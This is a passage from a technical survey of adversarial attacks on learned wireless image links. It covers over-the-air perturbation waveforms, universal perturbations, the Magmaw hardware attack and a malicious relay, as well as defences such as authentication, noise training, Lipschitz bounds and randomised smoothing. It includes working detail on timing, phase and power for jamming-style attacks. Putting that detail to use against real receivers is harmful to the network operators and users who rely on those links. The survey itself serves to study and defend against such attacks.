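If we again treat each complex symbol as two real numbers, and write $Q$ for multiplication by $q$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_a L = Q^\top \nabla_y L.$$

The encoder's Jacobian, which the attack on the image needed, no longer appears. Under a limit on average power, the most effective small waveform is proportional to the gradient itself, not to its sign as in FGSM:

$$a = \sqrt{kP_A}\,\frac{Q^\top\nabla_y L}{\lVert Q^\top\nabla_y L\rVert_2}.$$

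This waveform raises the loss by about $|q|\sqrt{kP_A}\,\lVert\nabla_y L\rVert_2$. To compute the waveform, the attacker has to know $q$ and $y$, which contains features that the device has not yet sent.

### What an outside transmitter has to get right

The effect grows with $|q|$, so it depends strongly on the attacker's distance from the receiver. Suppose received power falls with the fourth power of distance, and the attacker wants the perturbation to arrive with a tenth of the signal's power. At the same distance as the edge device, the attacker needs a tenth of the device's transmit power. At twice the distance it needs 1.6 times the device's power, and at half the distance about 0.6% of it.

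*Magmaw* (Chang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) limits its attack to between -20 and -10 dB relative to the legitimate signal, or 1% to 10% of that signal's power. The paper reports that older attacks that make a base station accept the attacker's signal in place of the real one typically need between -3.4 and +3 dB, or 46% to 200%.

The harm an attacker's waveform does depends on its phase as well as its power. If the waveform arrives rotated by an angle $\theta$ from the intended direction, the first-order increase in the loss is multiplied by $\cos\theta$. The increase is halved at 60 degrees and disappears at 90 degrees, and beyond that the waveform lowers the loss. At 2.4 GHz, a common Wi-Fi frequency, moving an antenna about three centimetres towards the receiver turns the phase by 90 degrees. The attacker's oscillator also runs at a slightly different frequency from the victim's, so the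 phase drifts during a transmission.

A receiver that corrects for fading makes this harder. It divides by $h$ and obtains

$$\frac{y}{h} = z + \frac{n}{h} + \frac{q}{h}\,a,$$

so the rotation that matters is that of $q/h$. The attacker may be able to measure $q$, but $h$ belongs to a path between two other radios.

Timing errors in the perturbation cause phase errors. Many modern links, including Wi-Fi, use orthogonal frequency-division multiplexing (OFDM), which spreads the symbols over many narrow frequency bands called subcarriers. A delay of $\Delta t$ rotates the perturbation on a subcarrier at frequency $f$ by $2\pi f\Delta t$. With 64 subcarriers, a delay of one sample (50 nanoseconds in a standard 20 MHz Wi-Fi channel) makes the rotation vary by almost a full turn from one edge of the band to the other.

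An attacker can synchronise the way an ordinary receiver does, by listening for the preamble, a publicly known pattern at the start of each packet. The attacker must detect the packet and then switch from receiving to transmitting before sending an aligned perturbation, so the beginning of the packet arrives unperturbed. In their work on identifying radio devices, Ma and colleagues allowed up to a millisecond of extra delay and found the attack weaker than one that covered the whole packet. An attacker who transmits continuously does not have to switch, but the perturbation is no longer aligned with the packet.

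The attacker can estimate $q$ using reciprocity, the fact that a radio path has the same gain in both directions. Chang and colleagues note that a Wi-Fi receiver periodically sends beacons, from which an eavesdropper can estimate the path back to the receiver. This works only if the receiver transmits on the frequency under attack, and the attacker needs a new estimate whenever something in the surroundings moves.

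In *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems*, Liu, Xu and colleagues identify the lack of synchronisation and the channel's effect on the attack signal as the challenges specific to wireless attacks. Their attack targets preambles, whose content is public. Chang and colleagues object that relying on known content does not help against learned features, which differ for every image.

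### One waveform for every transmission

A universal perturbation gets around much of this. The attacker prepares a single waveform that does harm on average over everything they cannot know:

$$\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(g(h f(x) + n + q\,T(a)),\,c\big)\Big] \quad\text{with}\quad \tfrac{1}{k}\lVert a\rVert_2^2 \le P_A.$$

The average is over images $x$, both channel gains, the noise, and random delays and phase rotations $T$. This is the radio version of expectation over transformation, the method used for printed patches. The attacker does all the computation in advance, and the transmitter only plays back the result during the attack.

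The waveform tolerates errors in timing, phase and channel knowledge as far as the training covered them, but it is weaker than one made for a known signal. If the loss were exactly linear around $y$, a perturbation with a completely random phase would leave the average loss unchanged. A waveform that works at any phase therefore depends on the loss being curved, so that a push across a decision boundary raises the loss more than a push the other way lowers it.

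Universal perturbations do not compensate for path loss. The attacker still needs the decoder, or a substitute similar enough that waveforms that harm it also harm the decoder.

### Attacks in simulation

Nan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Physical-layer Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-based Semantic Communications*, designed an early attack of this kind on an image link. The encoder sends image features as continuous values over a simulated OFDM link with Rayleigh fading. The receiver classifies the image, either directly from the features or after rebuilding it. The attacker has the trained networks and uses them to train a generator, a small network that turns a random number into a perturbation, so that the perturbation varies between transmissions.

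Training rewards the generator for causing errors on one class of image, penalises it for errors on the others and encourages it to produce varied waveforms. The attacker does not know which image is being transmitted, so it treats every image the same way. The attack is still selective because the perturbation pushes images of birds, for example, across a decision boundary while leaving most other images correctly classified.

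Nan and colleagues tested this at an SNR of 10 dB and an attack-to-signal ratio of -4 dB. Accuracy on the target class fell by 17 points for handwritten 2s, 18 points for birds in small photographs and 60 points for frogs in larger ones. The other classes lost fewer than 10 points. The quality of the rebuilt images hardly changed, and a person could still recognise the bird that the classifier got wrong. An earlier universal attack in the same comparison did much more damage, but it affected every class and visibly ruined the pictures. Nan and colleagues also trained a version to make the receiver give one chosen label to everything, which succeeded on up to 100% of the digits and small photographs.

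They call their perturbations imperceptible, which is true of the pictures but less so of the radio signal. With these settings the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) is 6 dB, so the perturbation has four times the power of the noise. Their equations also omit the perturbation's path gain $q$ and timing offset, which removes two of the main obstacles to the attack.

In their 2026 work on genetic search, Ho and colleagues restore more of those obstacles but attack simpler systems, learned links that carry plain messages of three, four or six bits in five, seven or eleven channel uses. These links have no sensor or image, but their decoders receive continuous values, as in DeepJSCC.

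The attacker wants to maximise the block error rate, the share of messages that the receiver decodes wrongly. A tiny change to the waveform usually leaves the number of errors unchanged, so the gradient of this rate is of little use. The attacker instead runs a search that starts with 100 candidate waveforms, some random and some based on gradients of a smoother loss. Over 250 generations, the search mixes pairs of candidates, adds random changes, scales each result back to the power limit and keeps the waveforms that cause the most errors.

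In the white-box version, the attacker knows the decoder's weights and is perfectly aligned with the signal. At an attack-to-signal ratio of -2 dB on a moderately good link, the best waveform caused errors in about 20% of four-bit messages, compared with 0.9% for Gaussian noise of the same power. At -6 dB, against the three-bit system, the attack caused errors in only about 0.1% of messages, though this was still about a hundred times the rate for noise (0.001%).

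The study also shows that the error rate measured during such a search is unreliable because it can easily overstate an attack's strength. The search tests each candidate on a single random draw of noise per message, which favours lucky candidates. In one test with four-bit messages, the winning waveforms averaged a 68% error rate during the search but 24% on fresh noise. With ten draws per message, the average during the search fell to 39%, but the final attack was no better.

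For the black-box version, the attacker trains several substitute links with the same number of bits and channel uses, and evolves waveforms against all of them together. This yields one waveform $u_j$ per substitute, scaled to length 1. The attacker then looks for the direction $v$ that these waveforms have most in common:

$$\max_{\lVert v\rVert_2=1}\ \sum_j \big|u_j^{H} v\big|^2,$$

where $u_j^H$ is the conjugate transpose of $u_j$. A plain average would not do, because waveforms with opposite signs or phases could cancel. The squared terms ignore both.

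More substitutes helped the attack up to a point. On a good link (14 dB of signal energy per bit relative to the noise), the block error rate was 0.05% with four substitutes and 1.4% with either ten or fourteen. Sadeghi and Larsson's black-box method from 2019 reached about half that with ten substitutes. At 7 dB, the two methods were practically equal. In a separate test, a waveform made for one network raised the error rate of four links with other designs from about 2.5% to between 7.4% and 8.7%. A convolutional network, the design least like the original, was affected most.

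Ho and colleagues then added fading, timing and frequency offsets, channel estimation errors and extra path loss to the simulation. They compared the error rate under attack with the rate on the same impaired link without an attack, so that they would not attribute the channel's own errors to the attack. The attack raised the error rate under every condition, though by less when the path loss was severe. They did not test the attack on hardware.

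### A test with real radios

Chang and colleagues did test their attack, Magmaw, on hardware, and presented it at the NDSS security conference in 2025. It also requires the attacker to know much less. The attacker knows that the target is a learned OFDM link and knows its carrier frequency, the coding rates that public standards allow and the distribution of $q$. The attacker does not have the networks' weights or architecture, cannot query the system and never sees its output. The attacker also does not know whether a transmission carries an image, video, speech or text, which constellation it uses or how its symbols are arranged over the subcarriers.

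The attacker first trains substitute links for all four kinds of data, using public datasets that differ from the target's. A generator then learns to produce waveforms that harm all of these links. Each training step randomly picks a constellation, a coding rate and both radio channels. It then repeats the waveform to cover the longest possible transmission, shuffles the waveform's values among the subcarriers, and applies a random delay and phase rotation.

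Each random input produces a different waveform, as in the attack by Nan and colleagues. According to Chang and colleagues, this variation matters because a receiver could estimate a fixed perturbation from the pilots, the known symbols that OFDM links include so that the receiver can measure the channel.

In the experiments, one software-defined radio sent features to another at 2.4 GHz while a third transmitted the perturbation from a single antenna. The sender and receiver had a direct line of sight in only some tests. The experimenters moved the attacker's antenna at random, recorded 2,000 measurements of its path to the receiver, and used them as the distribution of $q$ for training.

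Magmaw reduced the peak signal-to-noise ratio (a measure of picture quality) of received images by up to 8.04 dB at attack-to-signal ratios between -20 and -10 dB. That is more than a sixfold increase in the mean squared pixel error. Video lost more, up to 8.29 dB, because the decoder builds each frame from earlier ones, so errors carry over. The attack also changed the output of classifiers run on the received data. Chang and colleagues report an average success rate of 81.6% against a network that recognises human activities in video, which was 8.7% below that of an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier.

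Magmaw's extra training makes it more damaging than simpler universal attacks on the same link. An ordinary universal perturbation did up to 5.68 dB less damage to images than Magmaw, and one trained only to withstand timing and phase errors did up to 4.85 dB less. A perturbation trained on a link for plain messages did hardly more damage than random noise. This result is a reason for caution about Ho and colleagues' findings, because waveforms that transfer well between message links may not work on an image link.

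Magmaw is the best evidence that an outsider with little knowledge can do serious harm over the air. The test conditions were somewhat favourable to the attacker, though, because a real outsider would have to collect the 2,000 channel measurements from overheard beacons, without controlling the receiver.

### A dishonest relay

An attacker who already belongs to the network avoids most of these problems. Sagduyu, Erpek and Yener (2026), in *AI-Native Task-Oriented Semantic Communications over a Relay*, consider a relay halfway between the edge device and the receiver. The device broadcasts the features of a small colour photograph in 16 channel uses. Both the relay and the receiver hear this, and the relay then transmits its own version $r$ in a separate time slot or frequency band. The decoder takes in both signals together:

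$$y = \big[\,h_1 z + n_1,\ \ h_2 r + n_2\,\big],$$

where $h_1$ is the gain of the direct path and $h_2$ that of the path from the relay. An honest relay cleans up the features with a small network, which the designer trains jointly with the encoder and decoder. In simulation this raised accuracy by up to 42 percentage points over direct transmission, with the largest gains on poor links.

A dishonest relay passes the signal it has received, $y_R$, through a second network $\delta$ and adds the output to what it would normally send:

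$$r' = \mathcal{N}\big(r(y_R) + \alpha\,\delta(y_R)\big).$$

The normalisation $\mathcal{N}$ returns the relay's transmit power to its usual level. The attack network is small, with 51,000 parameters. It is trained to make the decoder's class probabilities as even as possible and to move them away from those the decoder would give without the attack. A penalty limits the size of the perturbation. After training, the relay runs the network only once per image and doesn't need to compute gradients or know the correct label.

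The attack reduced classification accuracy by up to 89.42% relative to the same system without an attack. A reduction that large leaves an accuracy of at most 10.6%, compared with 10% from guessing among the ten classes. Picture quality fell by up to 5.75 dB. In the worst case, the system may perform worse with the relay than without it.

This result assumes that the relay has a great deal of access. The relay trains the attack network alongside the communication system, using the architecture and weights of the receiver's classifier. Because it legitimately forwards the features, it has a noisy copy of $z$ before it chooses the perturbation, and the receiver is already set up to receive its signal. The perturbation and the forwarded features also leave the same antenna and pass through the same channel, so they arrive aligned in timing and phase.

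The figure is hard to compare with the others for two reasons. First, the published setting $\alpha = 0.2$ is not an attack-to-signal ratio, because the attack network also has a trainable gain that changes the size of its output. Second, Sagduyu and colleagues compare the attack only with an honest relay, not with a dishonest one that transmits pure noise in its slot, so we cannot tell how much of the damage required a learned perturbation.

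### Why the type of link matters

Nan, Ho, Sagduyu and their colleagues all assume analogue links, which, like DeepJSCC, have no fixed constellation. None of the systems has a separate error-correcting code, although the message links of Ho and colleagues learn some redundancy.

In a conventional digital link, the signal passes through several layers between the antenna and the application, and the receiver first rounds each symbol to the nearest constellation point. The table shows how far a symbol is from the nearest decision boundary, and how far it moves if it ends up on the wrong side, for three standard constellations with an average symbol power of 1.

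| Constellation | Distance to the boundary | Shift after an error |
|---|---|---|
| QPSK (4 points) | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 16-QAM (16 points) | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 64-QAM (64 points) | 0.15 | 0.31 |

At an attack-to-signal ratio of -10 dB, a perturbation spread evenly over the symbols has 0.32 times the signal's amplitude. On a clean QPSK link, rounding to the nearest symbol removes it completely. Errors appear only where noise or fading has already brought a symbol close to a decision boundary, or where the attacker concentrates power on a few symbols. An error-correcting code then repairs most of these errors if there are not too many.

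The last layer is authentication. The sender calculates a short tag from the packet and a secret key. The receiver recalculates the tag from the decoded bits and discards the packet if the two differ. An attacker without the key can still destroy packets by transmitting with enough power, but this is ordinary jamming, and the receiver detects the missing data and does not act on false features. To get false features accepted, the attacker needs the key or control of a device that handles the data before the sender adds the tag or after the receiver checks it.

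This kind of tag does not work with analogue features because the received data must match the sent data exactly, and noise on an analogue link changes every value.

The system Magmaw attacks lies between the two types. Its encoder and receiver both round the symbols to QPSK, 16-QAM or 64-QAM, but the rounded values go straight into a learned decoder without a conventional error-correcting code. Rounding without error correction makes errors rarer but larger. The attack worked with all three constellations. The link was slightly more robust with 64-QAM, even though its boundaries are the easiest to cross. This may be because an error in 64-QAM moves the symbol less than a quarter as far as one in QPSK, as the table shows.

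Encryption does not prevent this attack. In a further experiment, Chang and colleagues sent encrypted images over the learned link, and the attack still reduced picture quality by up to 5.88 dB. Encryption prevents an eavesdropper from reading the data, but this attacker did not need to read it. Only a check on the data's integrity would have exposed the change.

An error-correcting code may also protect less than usual when neural networks do part of the receiver's processing. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (2026) considers a neural receiver followed by a decoder for low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, a widely used family of error-correcting codes. "Unrolled" means that each round of the decoding algorithm becomes a layer of a network, so an attacker can compute gradients through the error correction as well. The stronger of the paper's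 two attackers knows the receiver's weights and the exact state of the channel. The other prepares a perturbation on one set of channels and uses it on new ones. Both add the perturbation directly at the antennas with perfect synchronisation, so the paper presents its findings as a weakness of the receiver model, not as an attack that would work over the air. An authentication tag would catch the wrong bits that a successful attack of this type produces.

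There is little evidence on fully conventional links. Nan and colleagues conclude that their learned system can be more robust than a link with an LDPC code and QPSK when the SNR is low. But they exposed the conventional link only to natural noise, because they held that adversarial attacks do not apply to it. They also compared the two links by image quality, which their attack is designed to leave intact. The comparison shows that the learned link tolerates noise well, but it provides little evidence about which link is easier to attack.

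If the edge device and the receiver share a key, a relay that only forwards digital packets cannot alter them without detection. The relay that Sagduyu and colleagues propose, however, improves accuracy by changing the features, so an end-to-end authentication tag would reject its output even when the relay is honest. Split systems that send their features as ordinary authenticated packets give up this gain and the other advantages of analogue transmission. But an outsider's waveform can at most interrupt these systems, and a man in the middle who intercepts the latent features needs a stolen key or a compromised device to change them undetected.

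## What the noisy channel does to an attack

An attack on the camera image must still work after the link has faded the signal and added noise, while a radio attack on the receiver is simply added to the received signal along with the noise. The networks also train with noise, which gives the decoder some protection.

### Planning for an unknown channel

An attacker who alters the image cannot foresee $h$ and $n$. They therefore look for the perturbation that does the most harm on average over the channels that might occur:

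$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{h,n}\Big[L\big(g(h f(x+\delta)+n),\,c\big)\Big].$$

Nobody can calculate this average exactly, so at each step of PGD the attacker simulates $K$ channels and averages the gradients:

$$J_f(x+\delta)^\top\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} H_j^\top\,\nabla_y L(y_j), \qquad y_j = h_j f(x+\delta)+n_j.$$

The encoder's Jacobian is the same for every channel draw, so it factors out of the sum. Each attack step therefore needs only one pass through the encoder, while the decoder runs $K$ times, once for each simulated channel.

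This is the same idea as expectation over transformation, which *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced for objects seen from many angles. Its tests on flat images combined Gaussian noise with random rotation, shifts, rescaling and changes in brightness. The researchers attacked 1,000 photographs and classified each one under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time and a correct label 0.9% of the time, compared with 70.0% for the original photographs. The randomness acted on the image and not on compressed features, so the figures do not carry over to a radio link, but they show that an attack can survive random variation if the attacker plans for it. Athalye and colleagues also found that a wider range of transformations generally required a larger perturbation.

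### Two ways to shift the received signal

Let $\Delta z = f(x+\delta)-f(x)$ be the change in the features that a change in the pixels produces. Under a sensing-input attack the decoder receives

$$y = hz + h\,\Delta z + n,$$

while a radio attack on the receiver puts $qa$ in place of $h\,\Delta z$. In both cases the attack shifts the received signal, and the noise scatters it around the shifted point.

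A fade on the legitimate path weakens $h\,\Delta z$ and the legitimate signal by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The fade does not weaken the radio perturbation, which has its own gain $q$.

Universal perturbations for the radio link rely on the same averaging over simulated channels, as in *Robust Semantic Communications with Masked VQ-VAE Enabled Codebook* (2022).

### An example with 100 pixels and 40 symbols

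A small example shows how much these differences matter. Images have 100 pixels and belong to one of two classes. A fixed pattern assigns $s_i = +1$ or $-1$ to each pixel. In the first class, pixel $i$ has the value $0.5 + 0.05\,s_i$, and in the second it has $0.5 - 0.05\,s_i$. The encoder computes a class score

$$t = 0.2\sum_{i=1}^{100} s_i\,(x_i-0.5).$$

For the first class, every term in the sum is 0.05, so the sum is 5 and $t = 1$. For the second class, $t = -1$.

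The device sends 40 real symbols with a total power of 40. It sends the score $t$ along one direction $u$ of length 1, which uses 1 unit of power. The other 39 units carry other features at right angles to $u$. The noise has variance 0.1 per symbol, so the SNR is 10 dB. The receiver measures the signal along $u$ and uses the sign of that measurement as the class. We set $h = q = 1$ and write $\Phi(a)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable is below $a$.

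Without an attack, the receiver gets a score of 1 for an image of the first class, plus noise with standard deviation $\sqrt{0.1} = 0.316$. It gets the class wrong with probability $\Phi(-1/0.316) = \Phi(-3.16)$, or 0.08%.

Now an attacker transmits with power 4, all of it along $-u$. The total noise power is $40 \times 0.1 = 4$, so the PNR is 0 dB, and the attack is 10 dB below the signal. The perturbation has length $\sqrt4 = 2$, so it moves the score from 1 to $-1$. The attack succeeds with probability $\Phi(3.16)$, or 99.9%.

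White jamming of the same power spreads 4 units over 40 symbols and adds only 0.1 to the variance of each. The standard deviation along $u$ rises to $\sqrt{0.2} = 0.447$, and the error rate rises to $\Phi(-2.24)$, or 1.3%. White jamming cannot push the error rate above 50% at any power, because it moves the score towards the correct side as often as towards the wrong one.

The aligned attack works because the class uses only a fortieth of the transmitted power. If the device put all 40 units into $t$, the score would arrive as $\pm 6.32$. The same attack would reduce its magnitude to 4.32, still almost 14 standard deviations from the boundary. A system that also has to rebuild the picture cannot put all its power into $t$.

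An attacker at the camera changes every pixel by 0.06 against the pattern, about 15 steps on the 255-step scale. This lowers the score by $0.2 \times 100 \times 0.06 = 1.2$, from 1 to $-0.2$. A linear encoder sends $-0.2$, and the attack succeeds with probability $\Phi(0.2/0.316) = \Phi(0.63)$, or 74%. Random changes of $\pm 0.06$ would mostly cancel in the sum and leave the error rate at about 0.16%.

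If the encoder instead hard-limits the score, it sends $+1$ when $t$ is positive and $-1$ when $t$ is negative. The small negative score becomes $-1$ before transmission, so the device sends the wrong class at full strength and the attack's success rate rises to 99.9%. The table gives the error rates for other pixel changes.

| Change per pixel | Score $t$ | Linear encoder | Hard-limited encoder |
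|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| 0.02 | 0.6 | 2.9% | 0.08% |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 26% | 0.08% |
| 0.06 | −0.2 | 74% | 99.9% |
| 0.10 | −1.0 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Hard-limiting prevents changes below 0.05 per pixel from altering the class, but makes larger changes more harmful. With the linear encoder, noise makes this threshold less sharp, so it can let smaller changes alter the class and stop larger ones from doing so.

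The next table keeps the pixel change at 0.06 and the attacker's radio power at 4 but makes the link worse. In the second row, the noise is ten times stronger. In the third, a fade halves the amplitude of the legitimate signal but not the attacker's.

| Link | No attack | Pixels, linear encoder | Pixels, hard-limited encoder | Aligned radio signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNR of 10 dB | 0.08% | 74% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
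| SNR of 0 dB | 16% | 58% | 84% | 84% |
| Fade to half amplitude | 5.7% | 62% | 94% | almost 100% |

Stronger noise pushes every error rate towards 50%. It makes the attacks less reliable but also causes errors even without an attack, so a noisy link is a poor defence. The fade weakens the attacks on the pixels but strengthens the radio attack, because it makes the attacker's signal larger relative to the legitimate one.

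Simulations with real networks are consistent with this. In the TwinViT paper, Fallahreyhani and colleagues varied the SNR from −5 to 20 dB. Their undefended link reconstructed attacked images better as the SNR rose, but it remained vulnerable to 20-step PGD on the pixels even at high SNR. Accuracy under PGD was generally lower with Rayleigh fading than without it, so the errors fading added outweighed any weakening of the attack.

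### Why aligned power does more harm

The noise in the example has a typical length of $\sqrt{40 \times 0.1} = 2$, the same as the aligned attack. It does so little damage because its length along the one direction that matters is typically only 0.316. The attacker's advantage is therefore a factor of $\sqrt{40}$, and it grows with the number of symbols.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, work out the same relationship for images. If a linear classifier makes errors at a rate $\mu$ under noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the nearest error is at a distance of

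$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, this distance is 0.23. In an image of 3,072 values, a typical noise sample has a length of 5.54, more than 20 times as far.

Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several image classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the classifier erred 1% of the time and used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the linear prediction. A designer who measures how often a link fails in natural noise can therefore roughly estimate how small a harmful perturbation might be, although nobody seems to have checked this relationship for the decoder of a split system.

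In the TwinViT simulations of a learned link, an optimised waveform generally did more damage than Gaussian jamming under the same power limit. Fallahreyhani and colleagues attribute this to the Gaussian jammer's energy not being aligned with the vulnerable directions.

### The least power that can cause a given distortion

How sensitive the decoder is to aligned perturbations should limit the damage they can do. *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses this to derive a bound on the attacker's power. From that bound, it argues against the common view that learned links are more fragile than conventional ones.

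Let $r$ be the signal the receiver would get without an attack, and $s$ the perturbation as it arrives, with average power $\rho = \mathbb{E}\lVert s\rVert^2$. The decoder rebuilds the image $x$, and the distortion is the squared error summed over all pixels. Its average is $D_0$ without the attack and $D_1$ with it. The sensitivity $G$ is a limit on how steeply the decoder's output can change: if the received signal moves by a distance $d$, the output moves by at most $Gd$. Mathematicians call $G$ a Lipschitz constant. By the triangle inequality,

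$$\lVert g(r+s)-x\rVert \ \le\ \lVert g(r)-x\rVert + \lVert g(r+s)-g(r)\rVert \ \le\ \lVert g(r)-x\rVert + G\lVert s\rVert.$$

The same inequality holds for root-mean-square values over all images and noise draws, so $\sqrt{D_1} \le \sqrt{D_0} + G\sqrt{\rho}$. Rearranging gives

$$\rho \ \ge\ \frac{\big(\sqrt{D_1}-\sqrt{D_0}\big)^2}{G^2}.$$

Zhang, Shao and colleagues derive this bound from a first-order approximation of the decoder, which is accurate only for small perturbations. The triangle inequality gives the same bound for perturbations of any size, even if the attacker sees the received signal, noise included, before choosing $s$.

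Halving $G$ makes the attacker's minimum power four times as large for the same two distortions. Training with noise tends to lower $G$, because a steep decoder amplifies noise. To first order, if $J_g$ is the decoder's Jacobian, the average error under noise is

$$\mathbb{E}_n\lVert g(z+n)-x\rVert^2 \approx \lVert g(z)-x\rVert^2 + \sigma^2\lVert J_g(z)\rVert_F^2,$$

where $\lVert J_g\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries of $J_g$. Training that minimises the left side therefore also pushes down the decoder's derivatives. The idea is much older than learned radio links. *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) credits Bishop with proving in 1995 that adding noise to a network's input and penalising its derivatives are essentially equivalent under some assumptions. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) likewise treats noise injection as a penalty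 on first derivatives, which smooths the function that the network learns.

The penalty is proportional to the noise variance, so a link trained at 20 dB gets a hundredth of the smoothing of one trained at 0 dB. The penalty also acts on the sum over all directions, whereas $G$ depends on the steepest one, so noisy training only loosely limits the steepness in that direction. For example, a decoder with 768 inputs that is steep in one direction and flat in all others can incur the same penalty as one that is about 1/28 as steep in every direction.

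Zhang, Shao and colleagues go further and bound $D_0$ itself by $N\sigma^2G^2$, where $N$ is the number of real symbols. With a target distortion $D^*$, the minimum power becomes

$$\rho \ \ge\ \left(\frac{\sqrt{D^*}}{G}-\sqrt{N\sigma^2}\right)^2,$$

as long as the expression in brackets is positive. The proof assumes that the decoder would rebuild the image perfectly if there were no noise. A system that compresses images loses some detail even on a perfect link, so the original bound with a measured $D_0$ is safer.

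None of this protects the sensing input. The training noise enters after the encoder, and the penalty contains no term for the encoder's steepness. Training may even reward a steep encoder, because moving the signals for different images further apart makes them easier to distinguish in noise.

### Learned and conventional links under attack

Zhang, Shao and colleagues measured how much power an attacker needs to ruin an image sent over a learned link and over a conventional one. The learned link was a DeepJSCC system that sent small colour photographs in 768 channel uses. The conventional link compressed the same images with the BPG format, added an LDPC code and used QPSK or 16-QAM. Both links had the same bandwidth and transmit power, and both attackers knew the whole system and saw the received signal before choosing a perturbation. An attack succeeded when the image's peak signal-to-noise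 ratio fell to 15 dB.

Against DeepJSCC, the attacker repeatedly moved the received signal a small step in the direction that raised the distortion fastest, until the distortion reached its target. This took less power than an adapted Carlini–Wagner attack. Against the conventional link, the attacker used the structure of the LDPC code to find the bits whose errors would spread most easily, then pushed the received symbols towards their decision boundaries, giving those bits ten times the normal weight. An attack trained by reinforcement learning needed about three times as much power in one setting at 12 dB.

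At an SNR of 12 dB, the best attack on DeepJSCC needed a power of 0.11, about 14 times the 0.0075 needed against the conventional link. In a second experiment, which sent channel measurements from a phone to a base station, the corresponding powers at 10 dB were 0.5 and 0.031, a ratio of about 16.

These results qualify the idea that rounding and error correction make conventional links hard to attack, because an attacker who sees the received signal can concentrate power on the symbols that noise has already weakened. The results also differ from those of Sadeghi and Larsson, who found a classical code more robust than a learned link. Their systems carried short messages, which arrive either right or wrong, with no gradual distortion.

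The ratio probably depends a great deal on how much damage the attacker wants. Because of the cliff effect, mild and total damage to a conventional image link take about the same power, whereas mild damage to a DeepJSCC picture takes less power than total damage. For a picture with a quality of 30 dB before the attack, the bound implies that reducing the quality to 25 dB instead of 15 dB cuts the minimum power by a factor of about 35. If the power needed in practice falls in a similar way, the advantage of 14 could disappear. The two failures also differ in kind, because a conventional receiver can detect that decoding has failed and request the image again.

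Zhang, Shao and colleagues also compare DeepJSCC with a conventional link theoretically. An attacker can always transmit white noise, which lowers the channel's capacity. At some power, the capacity falls below the rate that the target distortion requires, so that power is an upper limit on what is needed to defeat a conventional link. They conclude that DeepJSCC is more robust wherever the lower bound on the power needed to defeat it exceeds this limit. But capacity constrains every system that uses the channel, so the same white noise would also defeat DeepJSCC, and a valid lower bound for DeepJSCC cannot exceed the limit. The theory explains why a smooth decoder helps, but the evidence that it helps more than an error-correcting code comes from the experiments.

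### Wrong labels in good pictures

The bound and the experiments both concern distortion, but many attackers want to change the label the receiver gives the picture. In their work on adaptive systems, Fallahreyhani and colleagues define the attacker's goal as raising the task loss rather than merely distorting the received signal. If the label changes while $D_1$ stays close to $D_0$, the bound on the attacker's power is close to zero. The selective attack by Nan and colleagues was of this kind.

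The 100-pixel example shows the size of the gap. Suppose the receiver also redraws the class pattern from the received score $\hat t$, giving pixel $i$ the value $0.5 + 0.05\,s_i\hat t$. Moving $\hat t$ by 1 moves the picture by $0.05 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.5$, so $G = 0.5$. Without an attack, the noise causes a total distortion of 0.025. A picture quality of 15 dB corresponds to a total distortion of 3.16, and the bound gives

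$$\rho \ \ge\ \left(\frac{\sqrt{3.16}-\sqrt{0.025}}{0.5}\right)^2 \approx 10.5.$$

The aligned attack with a power of 4 changes the label 99.9% of the time, and the reconstructed image still has a quality of about 20 dB. With a power of 1, the attack changes the label half the time, and the image quality is about 26 dB. The bound is correct, but it gives no useful limit on either attack.

A similar bound for labels requires measuring the margin $m(r)$, the amount by which the decoder's score for the correct class exceeds the next highest score, and its sensitivity $G_m$. The label cannot change unless $\lVert s\rVert \ge m(r)/G_m$. A decoder that rebuilds pictures smoothly can still have small margins between classes that look alike.

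Zhang, Shao and colleagues note that their framework extends to receivers that reconstruct a function of the source needed for a task. That function could in principle be a list of class probabilities, but their experiments measure only distortion, and they do not report $G$ for any decoder. Their finding is therefore good evidence about attacks meant to ruin a picture but weak evidence about attacks meant to change a label.

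### Randomised smoothing

Noise can also provide a guarantee about labels directly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of its input. The smoothed classifier returns the class that wins the most votes. With two classes, if the winning class has probability $p$ under the noise, no perturbation shorter than

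$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the smoothed answer. For more than two classes, the radius is $\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the winner and the runner-up.

The proof asks which classifier would suffer most from a perturbation $\delta$, given only that it returns the winning class with probability $p$ when there is no perturbation. The answer is a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to $\delta$. For that classifier, the probability of the original class after the perturbation is

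$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

Every other classifier does at least as well. The expression exceeds one half when $\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < R$, so the original class keeps its majority.

In the example, $p = 0.9992$ and $\sigma = 0.316$, so $R = 0.316 \times 3.16 = 1$. This is exactly the distance from the received score to the boundary. Cohen and colleagues show that the radius is exact for a linear classifier. For a nonlinear one, the true distance may be larger.

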